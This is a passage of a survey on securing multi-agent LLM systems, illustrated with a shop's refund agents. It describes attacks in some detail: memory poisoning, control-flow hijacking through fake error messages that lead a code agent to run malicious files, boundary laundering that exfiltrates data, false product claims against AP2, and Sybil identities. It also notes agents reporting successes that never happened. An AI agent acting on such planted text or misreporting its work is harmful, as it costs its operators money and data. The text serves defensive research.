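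Even a monitor that reads everything may find nothing suspicious in any single message. Yang and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful instruction into pieces that look harmless until an agent combines them. In the shop, one message might say that premium customers don't need to send photographs, and another that a certain customer is now premium. An attacker could also mislead with true statements, reporting that the courier damaged 40 parcels this week and that the customer's street was on the affected route, without mentioning that this parcel arrived intact.

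A graph-based detector is more likely to catch such combinations than a filter that checks messages one at a time, because it considers several agents' messages together. However, Pan and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for relying on the general meaning of whole sentences and overlooking individual words. For example, "refund $90" and "refund $190" have similar general meanings, but the second costs the shop $100 more.

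### Containment and recovery

Suppose the monitor works, and the shop isolates the order agent 20 minutes after it read the poisoned product page. By then the false refund rule is in the orchestrator's notes and the case file. A new subagent has inherited the rule, and the payment agent has sent one refund and approved the customer for future ones. Isolating the order agent undoes none of this. Yang and colleagues summarise the problem as "containment is not recovery". Lowering an agent's trust score has the same limitation, because it reduces the agent's future influence but leaves in place what other agents have already stored.

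*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a full rollback must cover the original memory and everything derived from it, including summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, permissions, saved plans and shared files. It measures completeness against the affected items investigators have found. A cleanup can therefore appear complete while an undiscovered copy remains, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such copies can bring the contamination back. Restoring a database from a backup isn't enough either, because the false information may still be in the text an agent is working from (*Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, 2026).

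The shop could delete all the agents' memories, but it would lose the genuine records too. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested whether agents could remove a malicious memory and keep the harmless ones. They removed it in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but only 62.5% also passed the test for keeping the harmless ones.

*memorywire* (2026) reports a test that scores both goals together. The researchers put 30 malicious entries into an agent's memory and rated each cleanup method by

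$$RC = \text{HM}(ER, UR) \times RR,$$

where $ER$ is the share of malicious entries removed, $UR$ the share of useful memory kept, $RR$ a measure of how well the cleanup prevents the contamination from returning, and HM the harmonic mean. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Software that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the false entries sounded plausible. Tracing entries to their source and rolling back changes worked better.

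No automatic method short of wiping the memory could remove a malicious instruction embedded in a useful record from a trusted source. In the shop, such a record might be a note that a customer's kettle has a two-year warranty and that her refunds need no receipt. Deleting the note would also delete the warranty details, so the system sets such entries aside for a person to review.

*PropGuard* (2026) takes recovery further by repairing the agent where the contamination began, then rerunning the later steps with its corrected answer. This can replace a wrong assessment in the case file, but it can't bring back money that has left the shop's account. The shop would have to recover that separately, for example by asking the bank to reverse the payment.

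Research on recovery is scarce. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, classified only 2 of 452 safeguards as recovery measures. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found 27 works on recovery among the 435 it surveyed. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeds, how much information it loses or what resources it requires.

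## The case for demanding evidence and limiting authority

By the time a monitor flags the order agent, the payment agent may already have sent the refund. The fifth approach therefore puts the checks before the payment. Its supporters assume that any agent may be compromised, including one with a valid key and a good record. They want the payment agent to accept a claim only if someone outside the sender's control has recorded the event. They also want to prevent any message from triggering more than a person has authorised.

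### A refund request that carries its own evidence

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposed Proof-Carrying Messages, a format in which an agent attaches evidence to its claims. A separate service called the signer holds all the keys and does all the signing. Agents can send it requests but can't read its keys or edit its log. The shop's refund would work as follows.

1. The orchestrator asks the signer for permission to request refunds on the kettle order, up to $200, for the next hour.
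2. The signer shows these exact terms to Alice, an employee, who approves them. It logs its question and her answer, then issues a grant, a signed statement of what the orchestrator may request.
3. The orchestrator writes a message that asks the payment agent to refund $90 and claims that Alice approved it. It attaches the grant and the log records that support the claim.
4. The signer adds the time and a nonce, then signs the whole message as coming from the orchestrator. It doesn't check whether the claim is true.
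5. Ordinary code on the payment agent's side checks the signature, nonce, grant and records. Only then does the payment agent's model see the message, with a note on whether the evidence proves each claim.

The payment agent can check the records without a copy of the log. The signer hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash covers the whole log, then signs that hash. To prove that a record is in a log of $n$ records, the sender supplies at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ other hashes, which is 20 for a million records. The recipient combines them with the record's own hash and checks that the result matches the signed hash.

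The evidence also has to show what Alice approved. Agents choose the labels for their own tool calls, so a compromised orchestrator could label a harmless request to read a file "refund approved" and get her to approve the request. An early draft of PCM would have accepted her answer as proof. The current version requires three linked records of the action the orchestrator wanted to take, the question the signer asked Alice, and her answer.

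### Proven, unproven or failed

The checking code gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is proven if valid records from someone other than the sender establish it. It fails if the records don't match the log, contradict the claim or contain nothing that supports it. It is unproven if it has no evidence or the evidence is inconclusive.

An agent's report on its own work always counts as unproven. If the orchestrator runs a tool itself and reports success, the signer logs this as the orchestrator's own report. Proving the claim requires a separate program to run the tool and report the result directly to the signer. This also guards against unintentional errors, since language models sometimes report successes that never happened.

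If any claim fails, the code rejects the message. If a claim is merely unproven, the code lets the message through with a warning that the claim rests on the sender's word. The shop can be stricter and reject every refund request that lacks a proven approval.

Grants limit what an agent can request even when all its claims are true. An agent can pass on some of its authority if the person who approved the grant allowed this, but it can never pass on more than it has. If $\text{Sat}(C)$ is the set of requests that meet the conditions $C$ of a grant, the conditions $C'$ of any grant derived from it must satisfy

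$$\text{Sat}(C') \subseteq \text{Sat}(C).$$

If Alice had allowed delegation, a subagent could receive permission to request up to $90 on the kettle order. The signer would refuse to issue a grant for $250. It would also refuse one for $50 on any order, because that grant would not be limited to the kettle order. The recipient's code repeats these checks in case the signer makes a mistake.

### 712 false messages

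Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs of the signer with real software tests, web requests, file changes and human approvals. In 712 of them, the sender was lying or cheating, for example by inventing an event, altering a record, replaying an old message or exceeding a grant. PCM rejected 626 of these, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10.

All ten relied on stale evidence. In five cases, software tests had passed, but someone then changed the code and the tests failed. In the other five, an agent had written a file and later overwritten it. The records were genuine, but they proved only that the event had happened, not that the result still held. The shop could have a similar problem. If Alice approves a refund at 10:00 and learns at 10:15 that the kettle is intact, the grant stays valid until 11:00 because PCM has no way to revoke it. Ghosh advises recipients to reject evidence older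 than a certain age, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

The table compares PCM with models of six existing protocols and a combination of three of them.

| Protocol | What the recipient can check | False messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A2A with signed cards | The agent card | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 |
| Signed web requests (RFC 9421) | The sender's signature, the time and the nonce | 682 |
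| SCITT | Whether records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Whether a person authorised a purchase | 509 |
| AP2 | Whether a person authorised a purchase | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | All of their checks | 365 |
| PCM | Claims, records, grants and replay | 10 |

This comparison favours PCM. Ghosh built the six models from the protocols' specifications and added them after seeing PCM's results. Also, 450 of the false messages concerned software tests, websites or files, which the two payment protocols were never meant to cover. The results still show that the existing protocols leave a large gap.

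These results are weaker evidence of how PCM would do against an outside attacker, because Ghosh devised the false messages. PCM accepted 23 of 687 in the first round. In six of these, the sender used an approval given for a smaller or different request, such as a $5 approval to support a $50 refund. Ghosh fixed the flaws behind 13 of the 23 and repeated the test on a slightly larger set of similar messages.

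PCM also missed two of the four targets Ghosh set in advance, which were to accept no false messages and to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had suitable evidence. It proved 97.4% of those claims. It rejected two honest messages because the agent had contacted a website that returned an error, which PCM treated as a failure to reach the site. PCM met the other two targets, as no claim that relied only on an agent's own report counted as proven, and two separately written checking programs agreed on every message.

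### Trusting the signer

PCM requires the shop to trust the signer instead of its agents. Anyone who stole the signing key could forge messages from any agent, along with grants and log records. The shop also has to trust the programs that run tools for the agents. These programs are smaller and more predictable than a language model, and the shop can run them on separate machines, so relying on them and the signer instead of the agents is probably a good choice within one company.

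The courier agent is a harder case. The delivery company would need its own signer, and if the company were dishonest, that signer's records would be no more reliable than the courier agent's own claims. PCM also supports only four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that an agent contacted a certain site, and that an agent wrote a certain file. The courier agent could therefore prove that it had contacted the scanning system, but not that the system listed the parcel as damaged, which is the claim the refund depends on most.

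Ghosh doesn't try to prove that something did *not* happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach. PCM also doesn't stop a compromised agent from requesting anything its grant allows. A grant limits the size of each refund but not the number of requests, so a compromised orchestrator could request several $200 refunds for the same kettle within the hour. *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues more generally that the safety of an action depends on what has already happened as well as on what the agent is allowed to do.

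PCM needs little computing power. Checking a message takes about a millisecond, and a message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without evidence. The sender has to wait about a second for the signer to publish a hash that covers the latest records. Connecting every important tool to the signer is a larger burden, but it is necessary because PCM can't prove a result that only the agent reported.

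### Narrowing authority without a central signer

Other proposals let agents themselves narrow the authority they delegate. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this scope attenuation and requires that others can verify each step. A record of who delegated to whom isn't enough, because it can be accurate even when an agent passes on its full authority.

Ordinary login tokens often grant more access than an agent needs. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), an agent that should handle only projects also inherits access to personnel records. The agent can exchange its token for a narrower one, but this requires a network request for every delegation.

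A macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, avoids that request. The holder adds a condition and uses the old signature to compute a new one:

$$\text{sig}_2 = \text{HMAC}(\text{sig}_1, \text{"amount} \leq 90\text{"}).$$

HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key, and here the old signature is the key. The next agent receives only the new signature. It can add further conditions, but it can't remove this one without the old signature, which it can't practically recover. But anyone who checks a macaroon needs the secret that started the chain. *AIP* (2026) points out that every checker could therefore forge tokens. That may be acceptable within the shop, but the shop wouldn't want to share such a secret with the delivery company.

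*AgentCap* (2026) has each agent sign the authority it passes on. Its rules specify which types of agent may delegate to which others and how long the chain of delegation may be. At every step, the recipient checks whether anyone has revoked the authority, which PCM can't do. These designs are new, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that narrowing authority at each step is an intuition behind a few early proposals, not a settled consensus.

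### How honest agents can carry out an attack

The payment agent must be able to make payments, however narrow its authority. An attacker may be able to use that permission through a series of agents that are all doing their jobs. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrated this with an attack it called control-flow hijacking. The control flow of a multi-agent system is the order in which its agents act and call tools.

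Suppose a user asks a group of agents to show the contents of a file from a stranger.

1. The orchestrator tells the file agent to read it.
2. The file contains a fake error message, which claims that the only way to view the contents is to run the file as a program.
3. The file agent reports the error to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator looks for another way to complete the task and tells the code agent to run the file.
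5. The code agent runs it, and the program gives the attacker control of the computer.

Each step looks reasonable. The file agent reports what it read, the orchestrator responds to an error, and the code agent follows an instruction from the orchestrator. But the user never authorised a stranger's program to run. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, because a party that has a permission uses it for someone who lacks it.

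Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three frameworks with models from 2024. When the agents visited a malicious web page, the attack succeeded 45 to 64% of the time on average, depending on how the system coordinated its agents. Ordinary prompt injections almost never worked. Systems that used GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but they ran it in 58 to 90% of runs when the request came through fake errors. In one run, an agent refused to write the malicious program, so the file agent wrote one with a warning not to run it, and another agent then ran it.

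These rates are out of date, but the weakness doesn't come from any one model's poor judgement. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker's impact depends both on which agents the attacker can reach and on the authority that can be reached through them.

### Rules outside the model

The simplest way to limit authority is to give each agent only the tools its role requires. Cai and colleagues express this as

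$$\text{Access}(b) \subseteq \tau(\rho(b)),$$

where $\rho(b)$ is the role of agent $b$ and $\tau$ gives the tools allowed for that role. To give frameworks such as OpenClaw this limit, they propose a registry of permissions and a separate component, outside the model, that checks each tool call before it runs.

Role limits would stop the file agent from running programs, but they wouldn't stop the hijacking attack, because running programs is the code agent's job. A rule that blocks the attack has to depend on how the request reached the code agent.

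Ji, Wu and colleagues designed SEAgent to do this (*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, 2026). In one of their examples, a user installs a search agent from an outside developer. The search agent has hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search, and the smart-lock agent opens it.

SEAgent builds a graph of the messages and tool calls in each task. It labels each agent by whether its source is trusted, and each tool by properties such as how sensitive its actions are. Fixed rules then determine whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. One rule blocks changes with moderate or serious consequences if content from an unverified outside source could have influenced them, even through several other agents.

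Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent in their tests, and that agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from one another, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and wrongly blocked up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. But SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, so its protection depends on complete rules. It also depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked in the tests.

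The shop would struggle to write suitable rules. Nearly every refund depends on outside text, such as the product page or the courier agent's reply, so a strict rule would block genuine refunds too. SEAgent could ask an employee to approve each refund, but someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. SEAgent also has an option to always allow a pattern, and an employee who chose it would let attackers in again.

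### Separate channels for instructions and data

CaMeL, a defence from 2025, splits an agent into two models. The first receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program that determines which tools the agent can call. The second reads outside text but can't call tools. A web page can therefore influence the agent's answer, but it can't add new actions to the agent's plan.

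*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found that this protection can fail when agents work together. The researchers applied it to three GPT-5.2 agents and asked them to post a summary of job applicants on Slack for a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated this instruction as data. But the orchestrator then included the summary in its instructions to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

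The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message that one agent sends another into two parts. One contains instructions and can't include anything that came from a tool. The other contains data, which the recipient's planning model can't see. The orchestrator might write "refund the supplied amount to the original card" and put the $90 in the data part. Software tracks where each value came from and prevents the orchestrator from putting it in the wrong part.

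The researchers tested 949 attacks on each of five models, with these success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Few attacks succeeded against the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, even without multi-CaMeL, so the defence had little effect on their security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these models may still be vulnerable to better attacks. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the task success rate by about 25 percentage points on average and about 14 points for the two strongest models. CaMeL itself caused most of this loss, rather than the extra restrictions on messages.

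The loss occurs mainly because an agent must plan before it sees the data. If the courier agent reported that the parcel had gone to the wrong depot, an ordinary orchestrator could decide to contact that depot, but one using multi-CaMeL could do so only if its original plan had allowed for it. Control-flow hijacking exploits this freedom to change plans, so removing that freedom to block the attack also makes agents less useful.

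A fixed plan doesn't guarantee correct data either. Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL in a test where a homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker put a different ID in the message. The agent followed the right plan but gave access to the wrong person. In the shop, an attacker could substitute a false refund amount in the same way. A PCM grant would at least cap the loss on each request. CaMeL can enforce rules about data, though Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without any such rules.

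Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies only when agents form a tree, with each agent taking instructions from a single superior. It doesn't cover shared files such as the shop's case file. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing memory and privileges between agents may be a longer-lasting defence than filtering their messages. The shop could give each agent its own section of the file and show the payment agent only the amount, the order number and the approval. The payment agent would be harder to mislead, but it could no longer notice that the customer's photograph shows a different kettle.

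## What a valid signature proves when the sender may be compromised

Suppose the shop signs every message, and the order agent reads a product page where someone has planted a false refund rule. It follows the rule and tells the orchestrator that the shop owes the customer $190 for a $90 kettle. Its software adds a fresh nonce and signs the message with the order agent's key. All the orchestrator's checks pass, because the order agent did send the message and nobody has changed it. As Ghosh notes, a lying agent can sign false messages with its own key.

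Hiding the key from the model doesn't help, because an infected agent can send a signed message in the normal way without reading the key. In Ghosh's tests, a check of signatures, timestamps and nonces caught 30 of 50 replayed messages but none of the 192 messages in which the sender made a false claim.

Signatures can still limit what an infected agent does by stopping it from posing as another agent. If the payment agent obeys only requests signed by the orchestrator, an infected order agent has to persuade the orchestrator first. A signature also identifies the agent that sent the false claim, so the shop knows where to start cleaning up. The dispute is about how much protection this adds when the sender may be compromised.

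### Compromised signers

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as paying an expense claim that nobody had really approved. In one experiment, the claim came with an invalid proof of approval. Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick requested the payment or a similar action in just over half of the trials, but the code guarding the tool blocked every request. In another experiment, the attacker controlled enough signers to produce a valid proof of a false claim. Llama requested the action in every trial, and the code allowed it.

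Requiring several signatures makes this harder. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the collection of groups whose joint signatures authorise an action, the attacker has to compromise at least

$$\kappa = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} |Q|$$

signers. That is one if any manager can approve a payment, and two if it takes two managers out of three. But the formula assumes that honest signers never sign a false claim. Three agents that read the same poisoned case file might all do so.

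Authentication can also make agents too trusting. Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claims came with authenticated, delegated authority than when they were unsigned. They also acted on true claims more often, by a similar amount, so they were more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones. This experiment combined proof of identity with delegated authority, so either could have caused the effect. In a separate test, a label that showed only the sender's identity made no difference to Claude or Llama and made Nemotron much less willing to act.

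### Paul and Nandy's 91% fall

Paul and Nandy provide the best evidence that signing protects agents from one another. They reported that it cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, and they argue that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. But none of their four attacks, as they define them, requires a forged signature.

| Attack | Success without signing | Could a signature stop it? |
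|---|---|---|
| An agent's reply contains instructions | 36% | No, because the agent signs the reply as usual |
| A reply is so long that it pushes out the recipient's standing instructions | 28% | No, for the same reason |
| A reply imitates a message from the system | 34% | Possibly, if code labels each message with its verified sender and the model respects the label |
| An agent asks for work from an agent outside its normal chain | 26% | Only together with a rule about who may ask whom |

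If signing eliminated the imitation and delegation attacks and had no effect on the other two, the average would fall to 16%, about half the original rate but still far above 2.8%.

Something else in the setup probably contributed, such as the record of origin attached to each message. Or the researchers may have inserted some malicious messages directly into the channel, bypassing the agents' signing software. Recipients would have set these aside as unsigned, so the test would have measured protection against outsiders. The researchers also describe revising their attack texts to get past the agents' standing instructions, but don't mention revising them to get past the signatures.

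The 2.8% and 31% figures may not be directly comparable. With 50 texts for each type of attack, every success rate must be a multiple of 2%, so the average of four such rates must be a multiple of 0.5%. The 31% figure fits this pattern, but 2.8% doesn't.

### A preregistered test of signed requirements

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful experiment that separates the effect of signing from that of other checks. They studied what happens to a user's requirements as agents pass them on. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and methods before running any model. They later made several amendments, some after seeing results, but fixed each one before the tests or analysis it governed.

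In every run, an orchestrator read a request and sent instructions through a relay to two workers and a "merger", an agent that combined the workers' proposals into a final decision. One request, about access to a company's computers, required a supplier's remote access to be off whenever a security review was on. Each request also included preferences that would lead the merger to break a requirement if that requirement got lost.

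The researchers compared several ways for the orchestrator to pass on the requirements, including free text and a structured format. In a third version, the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and translated it into a formal rule. Ordinary code removed any item whose quotation wasn't in the request, signed the list, and later checked the final decision against every rule. If the decision broke a rule, the merger got one chance to correct it, and if that failed, the system refused to act.

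The researchers ran 48 tasks with six versions of the system under five conditions, for a total of 1,440 runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table shows the share of runs in which the system carried out a decision that broke a requirement. It omits the sixth version, in which they supplied a correct list.

| Condition | Free text | Structured | Structured, checked by a model | Unsigned list, checked by code | Signed list, checked by code |
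|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 62.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay shortens the instructions | 75.0% | 56.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay alters a requirement | 91.7% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
| False tool result tells a worker that a requirement has changed | 75.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False note tells the merger that a requirement is optional | 60.4% | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

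Across the three attacks, the average rate of unsafe decisions was about 76% with free text, 69.4% with structured instructions, 35.4% with unsigned lists and 9.0% with signed lists. Signing therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement from structured instructions to signed lists. Signatures made a difference only when the relay altered a requirement. In that case, without a signature, the code enforced the attacker's version.

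The system never accepted an altered list, but this was guaranteed because any change invalidates the signature. It also refused to act in nearly all of those runs, so an attacker who controls the relay can still stop the work, even if they can't change the decision.

Even without an attacker, the system declined to act in 39.6% of runs with signed lists. It made a correct decision in 43.8%, the same share as with structured instructions. Mistakes in the orchestrator's lists caused all the remaining unsafe decisions, which disappeared when the researchers supplied correct lists.

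Chen and colleagues repeated the main tests on 36 tasks with two other small models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. Signing again stopped every altered list. But without an attacker, both models made more unsafe decisions with signed lists than with structured instructions (11.1% against 2.8%, and 16.7% against 8.3%), because the code enforced rules that the orchestrator had copied or translated wrongly.

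### One hostile line before signing

The researchers then attacked the step before the signature. They added one line to the text the orchestrator read, in which they withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The orchestrator's key remained safe, and nobody changed the list after the orchestrator signed it. The table shows the share of runs with unsafe decisions.

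| Model | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, hostile line | Unsigned list, hostile line | Structured, hostile line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 80.6% | 72.2% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 100% | 97.2% |

Every unsafe decision with a signed list came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it. Checking the quotations didn't help, because the hostile line was in the text the orchestrator received, so a quotation from it was genuine. With gpt-oss-20b, the signed and unsigned lists were identical in content, and the researchers attribute the signed lists' apparently better results to differences in how the later agents responded.

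In the shop, the hostile line could be a claim in the customer's complaint that the shop no longer requires a photograph. If the orchestrator acted on it and left the photograph requirement out of its instructions, its signature would protect the incomplete instructions from tampering all the way to the payment agent.

Chen and colleagues propose eight rules for checking a list before signing it, and test six of them in code. For example, every item must quote the request, and an item counts as mandatory only if the quotation contains a word such as "must". Every sentence in the request that contains such a word must also appear in the list. If any check fails, the code does not sign the list.

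Applied to recorded runs, these checks blocked all 76 unsafe decisions that had followed the hostile line, mainly by detecting that a requirement was missing from the list. They also blocked 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b.

Only four of the 22 harmless requests refused with Qwen3-8B would have led to a correct decision. Of the rest, 11 had already ended without a decision and seven would have led to an unsafe one. The share of correct decisions fell by 8.3 percentage points with Qwen3-8B and 2.8 with gpt-oss-20b, and stayed the same with gemma-4-12b.

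The perfect score against the attack is a best case, because the researchers took some of the words the checks look for from the attack texts and didn't test reworded attacks. An attacker could also get past the checks by leaving the quotation intact and corrupting only the formal rule. The proposed rules include asking a person to confirm the most important requirements before signing. That might catch this kind of corruption, but the study didn't test it.

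### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the same weakness. AP2 lets an agent shop for someone using mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of AP2, pointed out that correct cryptography doesn't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy.

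In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight as high risk. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a system they built, because they found no complete public deployment. AP2's mandates protect a transaction after signing, but not the product data, tool results and messages that shape it beforehand.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured how easily a dishonest merchant could exploit this by writing misleading product descriptions. Their first attack, which made the shopping agent look up another user's payment details, succeeded in 90% of trials. The second, which changed the contents or price of the cart, succeeded in 56%. Both rates are for the small Gemini model that AP2's sample agents use by default.

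The third attack contained no instruction, only a claim in the description, for instance that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The default model chose the more expensive product in 23.3% of trials, and its successor did so in 73.3%. Among other recent models, the rate was 67.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. A model can therefore learn not to rely on such claims, but protocol designers can't assume that every company will use such a model.

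Louck and colleagues also designed a defence that prevents the agent from choosing whose payment details to look up and compares the signed cart with the products and prices the merchant displayed. It blocked the first two attacks without rejecting honest purchases. It rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from the third attack, because the more expensive product and its price were genuine.

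The researchers therefore added a rule that asks the user to confirm when the agent picks a more expensive product and the user hasn't set a budget. The rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user hadn't set a budget, but none of the eight where the user had.

Replay is easier to prevent because the recipient doesn't have to judge whether a purchase makes sense. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), a check that accepted each mandate only once, and only in its original context, caught every reused mandate, while a basic check caught none. AP2 has since added its own defences against replay.

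### What each check can stop

The table compares signatures, nonces and independent evidence (records from a party the sender doesn't control). The comparison applies when the nonce is inside the signed text and the recipient stores it.

| Attack | Signature | Nonce | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider writes in an agent's name | Stops it, because the outsider lacks the agent's key | Doesn't help, because the outsider can invent a new one | Stops false claims, but not a harmful request that makes none |
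| Someone alters a message in transit | Stops it, because the text no longer matches the signature | Doesn't help, because the attacker can leave it unchanged | Exposes altered facts that contradict the records |
| Someone replays a genuine message | Doesn't help, because the copy has a valid signature | Stops it, because the recipient has seen the nonce before | Helps only if the records show that the action has already happened |
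| An infected agent sends a false message | Doesn't help, because the agent signs with its own key | Doesn't help, because the agent's software adds a new one | Stops claims that the records don't support, but not harmful requests within the agent's authority |
| Someone corrupts the information before an honest agent signs | Doesn't help, because the signature covers the corrupted version | Doesn't help, because the message is new | Helps if someone compares the message with a reliable source, but not if the source is false too |

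Independent evidence can verify the widest range of claims, but only where a suitable record exists. The shop has no record of what happened in the courier's van.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Nobody has yet tested all five attacks on the same agents. An experiment could run a system like the shop's with no protection, with signatures and nonces, with independent evidence, and with both defences together. It should use current models and let the attacker adapt to each defence. The infected agent would have to send its messages through its normal signing software so that they all carried valid signatures. The researchers should count the requests, the payments that go through, and the genuine refunds that each defence blocks.

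Runs with the infected agent would provide the decisive comparison. In some, code would check the signature without telling the recipient's model who had signed. In others, the model would also be shown the verified sender, or the full record of where the information came from. If harmful payments were as common in all these runs as in unsigned ones, signing would protect only against outsiders. If they fell only when the model was given the full record, that would support provenance as the explanation for Paul and Nandy's result. Harmful payments might also rise when the model was shown a verified name, as the results on delegated authority suggest.

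Zhu and colleagues attempted an experiment that combined message routes, signing and tool checks in one workflow. They excluded it from their results after finding that some intermediate agents had passed on incorrectly formatted messages. They also suggest combining authentication with limited authority and independent checks of the facts, but they haven't tested this.

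## Who counts as one agent: fake identities and voting thresholds

An attacker who can't steal or forge a key can usually create new ones. If a fraudster registers a hundred agents with the shop, each with its own key pair, every message they sign will pass the signature and nonce checks. This is a Sybil attack, and it threatens every defence that counts participants, including majority votes, limits on the number of Byzantine agents, and reputation scores. In impersonation, an attacker instead takes the place of one existing agent, so the number of participants stays the same. Bappy and colleagues call this a Sybil attack too.

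### Douceur's argument

Suppose the shop sends doubtful claims to outside assessors that it knows only through their messages. Douceur considered two ways to check whether such assessors' identities belong to different parties.

The shop could test each assessor's resources, for example by setting a computing puzzle that takes an ordinary machine all the time allowed. A fraudster with one ordinary machine then couldn't pose as two assessors. But the shop must make the puzzle easy enough for the least powerful honest assessor, so a fraudster with $\rho$ times that assessor's resources can pose as $\lfloor \rho \rfloor$ assessors ($\rho$ rounded down). The shop also has to test everyone at the same time, because if it tests newcomers as they arrive, one machine can solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of identities.

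Alternatively, the shop could accept a newcomer if enough of its existing assessors vouch for them. If it asks for three endorsements, a fraudster who gets three identities accepted can use them to endorse as many more as they like.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" that participants have similar resources and coordinate their checks. Resource tests are probably even weaker for AI agents, because one program can run a thousand of them on a rented model, and each costs almost nothing while idle.

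*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that an authority solves the problem only if it gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this. If an authority issued a certificate to every email address, an attacker with many addresses would get many certified identities.

### Seven honest agents

Suppose seven honest assessors vote on refunds and a fraudster adds $s$ fake ones. Unless the assessors use both signatures and a firm deadline, the classical bound of $3f+1$ members for $f$ Byzantine ones applies. Here $f = s$ and the group has $7+s$ members, so the condition is

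$$7 + s \geq 3s + 1, \quad \text{or} \quad s \leq 3.$$

| Fake identities | Total members | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | The group is just within the bound |
| 4 | 11 | The bound fails, and the honest assessors no longer hold two thirds of the votes |
| 7 | 14 | A plain majority vote ends in a tie |
| 8 | 15 | The fakes win a plain majority vote |
| 14 | 21 | The fakes win a vote that requires two thirds |

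With four fakes, the fraudster can block any decision that requires two thirds of the votes, and no procedure can guarantee agreement among the honest assessors, but the fraudster still doesn't control the decision.

These figures hold only if the honest assessors all vote the same way. If they split four to three, two fakes on the losing side are enough to reverse the result.

Recruiting more honest assessors helps only if fakes are hard to create. With 70 honest assessors, the fraudster needs 35 fakes to break the bound and 71 to win a majority, but a script can create 71 agents almost as easily as eight.

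### Registering, voting and praising

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Security of Internet of Agents*, describe how a fraudster could forge thousands of agent cards in a system built on A2A, register them with the agent that coordinates the vote, and cast a ballot with each. They did not test this scenario.

Fake agents can also praise one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of one agent that registers four identities. Three of them report good experiences with the fourth, so a stranger who looks it up finds good reviews. The reputation system counts endorsements but cannot detect that they all come from the same party.

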